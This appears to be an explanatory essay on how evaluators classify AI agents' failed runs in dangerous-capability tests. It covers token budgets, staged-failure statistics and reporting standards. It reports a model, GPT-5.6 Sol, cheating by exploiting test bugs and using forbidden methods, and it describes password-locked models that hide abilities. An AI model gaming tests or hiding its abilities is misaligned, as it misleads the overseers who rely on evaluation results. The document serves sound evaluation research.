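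Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities usually want to know what anyone could get a model to do. Under an example protocol that METR published in March 2024, they score the model on a set of tasks, raise the score to allow for improvements others might make later, and compare the result with a threshold chosen in advance. The score is roughly how long a task can take a person before the agent fails it more often than not. METR thought that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophic harm by acting on its own. The causes of failure affect how far the score should be raised. If a model scores 50 minutes and a badly described tool caused half its failures, its score might pass one hour once someone rewrites the description.

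### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

Evaluators use better prompts, better tools or some extra training to draw out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation, but they can't try every possible improvement before a test. METR's elicitation guidelines, also from March 2024, suggest a method that takes less work. Evaluators make basic improvements, run the tasks, and then handle each remaining failure according to how easily someone could fix it. METR wanted to measure what a model could do with moderate extra work because a thief or an employee might modify the model, and because many users will try different prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the particular test tasks without removing the underlying ability.

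| Kind of failure | Test | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The agent's code cuts off the task instructions; the agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix every case, even in the final test |
| Real | No obvious fix exists, and the model may not be able to learn the skill easily | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks, then leave whatever remains |
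| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and leave whatever remains |

Evaluators improve the agent using development tasks and score it on separate test tasks. When a run fails in the final test, they can repair the fault and run the task again, patch the one mistake and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

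Failures caused by bugs in the agent's code, the task or the infrastructure are always spurious. Failures caused by the model's bad habits are harder to judge, and METR offers three signs that they are spurious: an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct the habit, a model such as GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and it leads to errors in the same direction each time. Always assuming a task is easier than it is would count as spurious. Sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how many tokens an approach will use is a real failure, since no single reminder would correct both errors.

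The seven causes in the codebook do not correspond exactly to METR's categories, which classify failures by how hard they would be to fix rather than by what went wrong.

| Cause | Where METR's lists would put it |
|---|---|
| Malformed command | Usually spurious |
| Tool misuse | Usually a tradeoff; spurious if a standing note about the tool would prevent it |
| Context loss | Spurious if a bug cut off the instructions; a tradeoff if a summary left something out; real if the model had the information and could not use it |
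| Looping | Spurious if the model is fixated on one unhelpful action; a tradeoff if it persists too long with poor strategies in general |
| Premature termination | Usually spurious if plenty of budget is left |
| False claim of completion | No entry; it depends on the error behind the claim |
| Missing domain knowledge | Real, unless the same short text added to every prompt would supply the fact |

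The archive run's failure is spurious, because keeping the instructions in view would help on almost any task. The failure in the second version of that run, where the rule stayed in view, is probably real.

METR cautioned that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the categories are natural ones. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The caution seems right, because whether a fix is "obvious" depends on how long someone has looked for one and on the tools available. The 2024 guidelines count it as a real failure when a long task won't compress into the context window. Two years later, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used automatic summaries of the history as one of three deliberately simple techniques. The summaries still lose information, as the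 compaction experiments showed, but the label "real" can become outdated as tools improve.

### From o1 to the models of 2026

METR used the idea of a spurious failure when it tested OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024. The results appear in system cards, which describe developers' tests of new models. The September edition of the *o1 System Card* covers o1-preview. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on that model's abilities, partly because so many of its failures looked fixable. METR thought only a small proportion reflected fundamental limits.

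The December 2024 edition of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* reports that, after adapting its scaffold to o1, METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious. These included failures to use the tools correctly. METR had tested an earlier version of o1 than the one OpenAI released, and did not know which tool formats the model had trained with. In a simple scaffold, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. After slight changes, such as having the agent choose among six options at each step, it did about as well as people with two hours per task.

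The share of o1's failures that were easy to fix was probably lower than the 70% classed as spurious. A METR researcher later explained that the criteria for "spurious" were broad and included many problems that small changes to the scaffold would probably not solve. The researcher estimated that, with earlier models, a small amount of effort could fix about half of such failures. If the same held for o1, about 35% of its failures were easy to fix, though this figure is the product of two rough estimates.

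By November 2025, METR was using "spurious" for a narrower problem, faulty tasks. It read many failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks assumed tools the agent lacked or had ambiguous instructions. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Dropping seven faulty tasks raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The new estimate is well within the original uncertainty range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours, and the same change raised GPT-5's estimate by about as much.

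METR called this check "highly biased" because it looked only at failed runs. A faulty task can also let an agent pass undeservedly, and reading only failures misses those cases. The scaffold made a larger difference than the faulty tasks did. METR's preliminary estimate for the same model was under an hour in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, on a somewhat different set of tasks.

UK AISI has similarly put more weight on the test set-up. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) describes a checklist under which researchers find and fix egregious failures and report the attempts that didn't help as well as those that did.

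Agents now rarely fail tests of some abilities. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity tests, so task length now limits what the tests can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Arguments based on a model's failures matter more where the developer still says the model falls short, as OpenAI does for AI self-improvement.

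### Why the first cause hides the later ones

Suppose an agent attempts a task 100 times, and the task has a step that needs expert knowledge. In 60 runs, the agent fails before reaching that step because of generic errors such as malformed commands and lost instructions. The other 40 runs reach the step, and 10 of them succeed. Generic errors therefore account for 60 of the 90 failures, or two thirds.

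It is tempting to conclude that fixing the generic errors would produce 70 successes. But fixing an early error only lets a run continue to the expert step, where it can still fail. The success rate is a product:

success rate = share of runs that reach the step × success rate among those that reach it

At present, 40 of 100 runs reach the step that requires expertise and a quarter of those succeed, so the overall success rate is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Without generic errors, all 100 runs would reach the step, and if a quarter of them succeeded, the total would be 25. If evaluators could fix only half of the generic errors, 70 runs would reach the step and about 17 or 18 would succeed. The table of causes attributes two thirds of the failures to generic errors because it records only the first thing that stopped each run. Most of the 60 runs stopped by generic errors would probably have failed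 later for lack of expertise.

The figure of 25 assumes that the 40 runs that got through are typical of all 100. That can be wrong in either direction:

- **Too high.** Suppose half the runs used an easy version of the task and half a hard one. On the easy version, 35 of 50 runs reached the step and 10 succeeded. On the hard version, only 5 of 50 reached it and none succeeded. The runs that got through were mostly easy ones, and fixing the generic errors would produce about 14 successes.
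- **Too low.** Suppose 20 of the 40 runs reached the step without trouble and 8 of them succeeded, while the other 20 spent most of their tokens recovering from errors and only 2 succeeded. Without the generic errors, every run would arrive with its budget intact, and about 40 would succeed.

Even if the 40 runs are typical, chance adds more uncertainty. With 10 successes, the 95% interval for the success rate at the expert step is about 14% to 40%.

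Evidence that a model lacks an ability depends more on how many runs reached the difficult step than on the total number of runs. If 40 runs reach it and none succeeds, the success rate there is probably below about 7%. If only three out of 1,000 runs reach it and none succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 63%.

In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) tested six models on two multi-stage exercises in a controlled computer network. An expert had divided the longer exercise into ten subtasks, and no agent reached the last three, even in the run that made the most progress for each model and set-up. The researchers warn that a blank in their results means an agent never reached a subtask, which is different from scoring zero on it. Those runs therefore contain no direct evidence about whether the models could have done the last three.

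An evaluator can often test the difficult step directly by starting runs from a state where the earlier steps are already complete. This takes less work than fixing every generic error, and it removes the assumption about typical runs. It can still overstate ability, because an agent that starts from a tidy state hasn't had to reach that state itself. Continuing the actual failed runs after a patch, with controls as in the re-run tests, avoids that problem but takes more work.

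### When the budget runs out

A run that stops at its token limit is by itself weak evidence about ability, since the agent may have been close to an answer or stuck. METR's 2024 lists would put such runs in different categories depending on the reason. If someone set the limit wrongly, that is a bug and the failure is spurious. If the agent was too careful, the failure is a tradeoff. The simplest way to find out whether more tokens would have helped is to raise the limit.

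McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with large token budgets. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. For cybersecurity, they used existing data with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. Agents could summarise their history and submit more than one answer. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, mathematics, command-line work and a broad test of expert knowledge, and newer models usually scored higher at large budgets.

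Raising the token limit helps some tasks more than others. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the results look the same as those of a model that can't handle difficult work. About 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. One longer exercise would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of cyber task they could do reliably from about two hours to about 14.

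More tokens don't help everywhere. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on its software tasks and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million.

Some of the gains also came when agents were told whether each submission was correct, as they were in one of McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions and in all of the cyber data. People using an agent for research or programming often don't have this feedback, so those scores may be higher than they could achieve with the agent. The feedback is less artificial in cybersecurity, where an intruder can usually see whether an attempt worked.

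Evaluators can guard against the problem by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at about $10, and the maximum below $60. Costs add up over many tasks and repeats, but evaluators could usually afford one batch of longer runs on the tasks that most often hit the limit.

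### How the choice of labels changes the result

In the example of 100 runs, the success rate depends heavily on what the evaluator does with the 60 that failed early:

| Treatment of the 60 early failures | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Call them real and leave them | 10% |
| Call them faulty tests and discard them | 25% |
| Call them spurious, fix the faults and run again | About 25%, if the runs that got through are typical |
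| Call them spurious and count them as successes | 70% |

METR's guidelines allow the treatment in the last row. It makes sense when the error came after the difficult part, for instance when an agent found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format. It can also give a deliberate overestimate where caution matters more than accuracy. Applying it to an early error means assuming that the agent would have got everything afterwards right.

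A developer that wants to release a model without expensive precautions benefits from the 10% figure, while someone who wants to advertise the model or raise the alarm about it benefits from the 70% figure. None of them has to misreport the logs to support the figure they prefer, because many failures are on the border between "real" and "spurious".

Labels on apparent successes can matter even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. It exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks ruled out. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted those runs:

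| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

When an agent cheats, the run doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task honestly, so none of the three ways of handling such runs is clearly right. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

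METR's guidelines try to limit this freedom by having evaluators settle their rules before the final test. The evaluators work through the failures on the development tasks until they have dealt with every major type or, if new types keep appearing, with the five most important. Then they apply the same decisions to the test runs. They summarize every run that counts as a failure and give the reason it failed. An outside reviewer reads the logs to check that no spurious failures remain in the count and that the evaluators had a fair chance to deal with the rest.

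The guidelines also describe warning signs that a reviewer can check for without judging individual labels. If excluding or re-running attempts makes the total score significantly lower, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. Evaluators can also try the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which hides its abilities unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the procedure doesn't uncover abilities that the evaluators know are there, its results for other models are less reliable.

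Most of these rules guard against understating ability, which is reasonable when the ability is dangerous. But METR acknowledges that wrongly treating failures as spurious would overstate what a model can do. An exaggerated warning can trigger costly precautions and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

The strength of an outside review depends on how independent the reviewer is. METR tested both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published report. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the approval process did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR says the public shouldn't treat these evaluations as formal oversight. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access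 to logs and keeping a public register of the known faults in each benchmark. Both would make it easier for someone without a contract to challenge a label.

### What a report should contain

A reader who has to decide whether failed runs show a lack of ability needs the following:

1. **The claim.** State which ability is in question, whether the claim covers this agent or the model in anyone's hands, and what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. Fix the threshold before the test.
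2. **The set-up.** Name the exact version of the model and the scaffold, and list the limits on tokens, turns, time and money. Show how the success rate changed as the budget grew.
3. **The full count.** Account for every run, including test faults, refusals, cheating and runs that hit a limit. If a disputed label changes the result, report the result under each reasonable choice.
4. **The failures.** Give a short description and a cause for each failed run, and the reason for calling it spurious, real or a tradeoff.
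5. **The stages.** Report how many runs reached each difficult step and how many got past it.
6. **The repairs.** List every attempted fix, including those that didn't help, and say what re-running showed.
7. **The limits of access.** Say what the evaluators could not see, which of the developer's statements they relied on without checking, and who could have stopped publication.
8. **The review.** Name the outside reviewers, say which logs they read, and explain how others can apply to see them.
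9. **The estimate.** Give a range and the assumption behind it. For the 100 runs, that might read: "The agent succeeded in 10 runs. Only 40 reached the expert step, and a quarter of those succeeded. If those 40 are typical, removing the generic errors would raise the success rate to somewhere between 14% and 40%."
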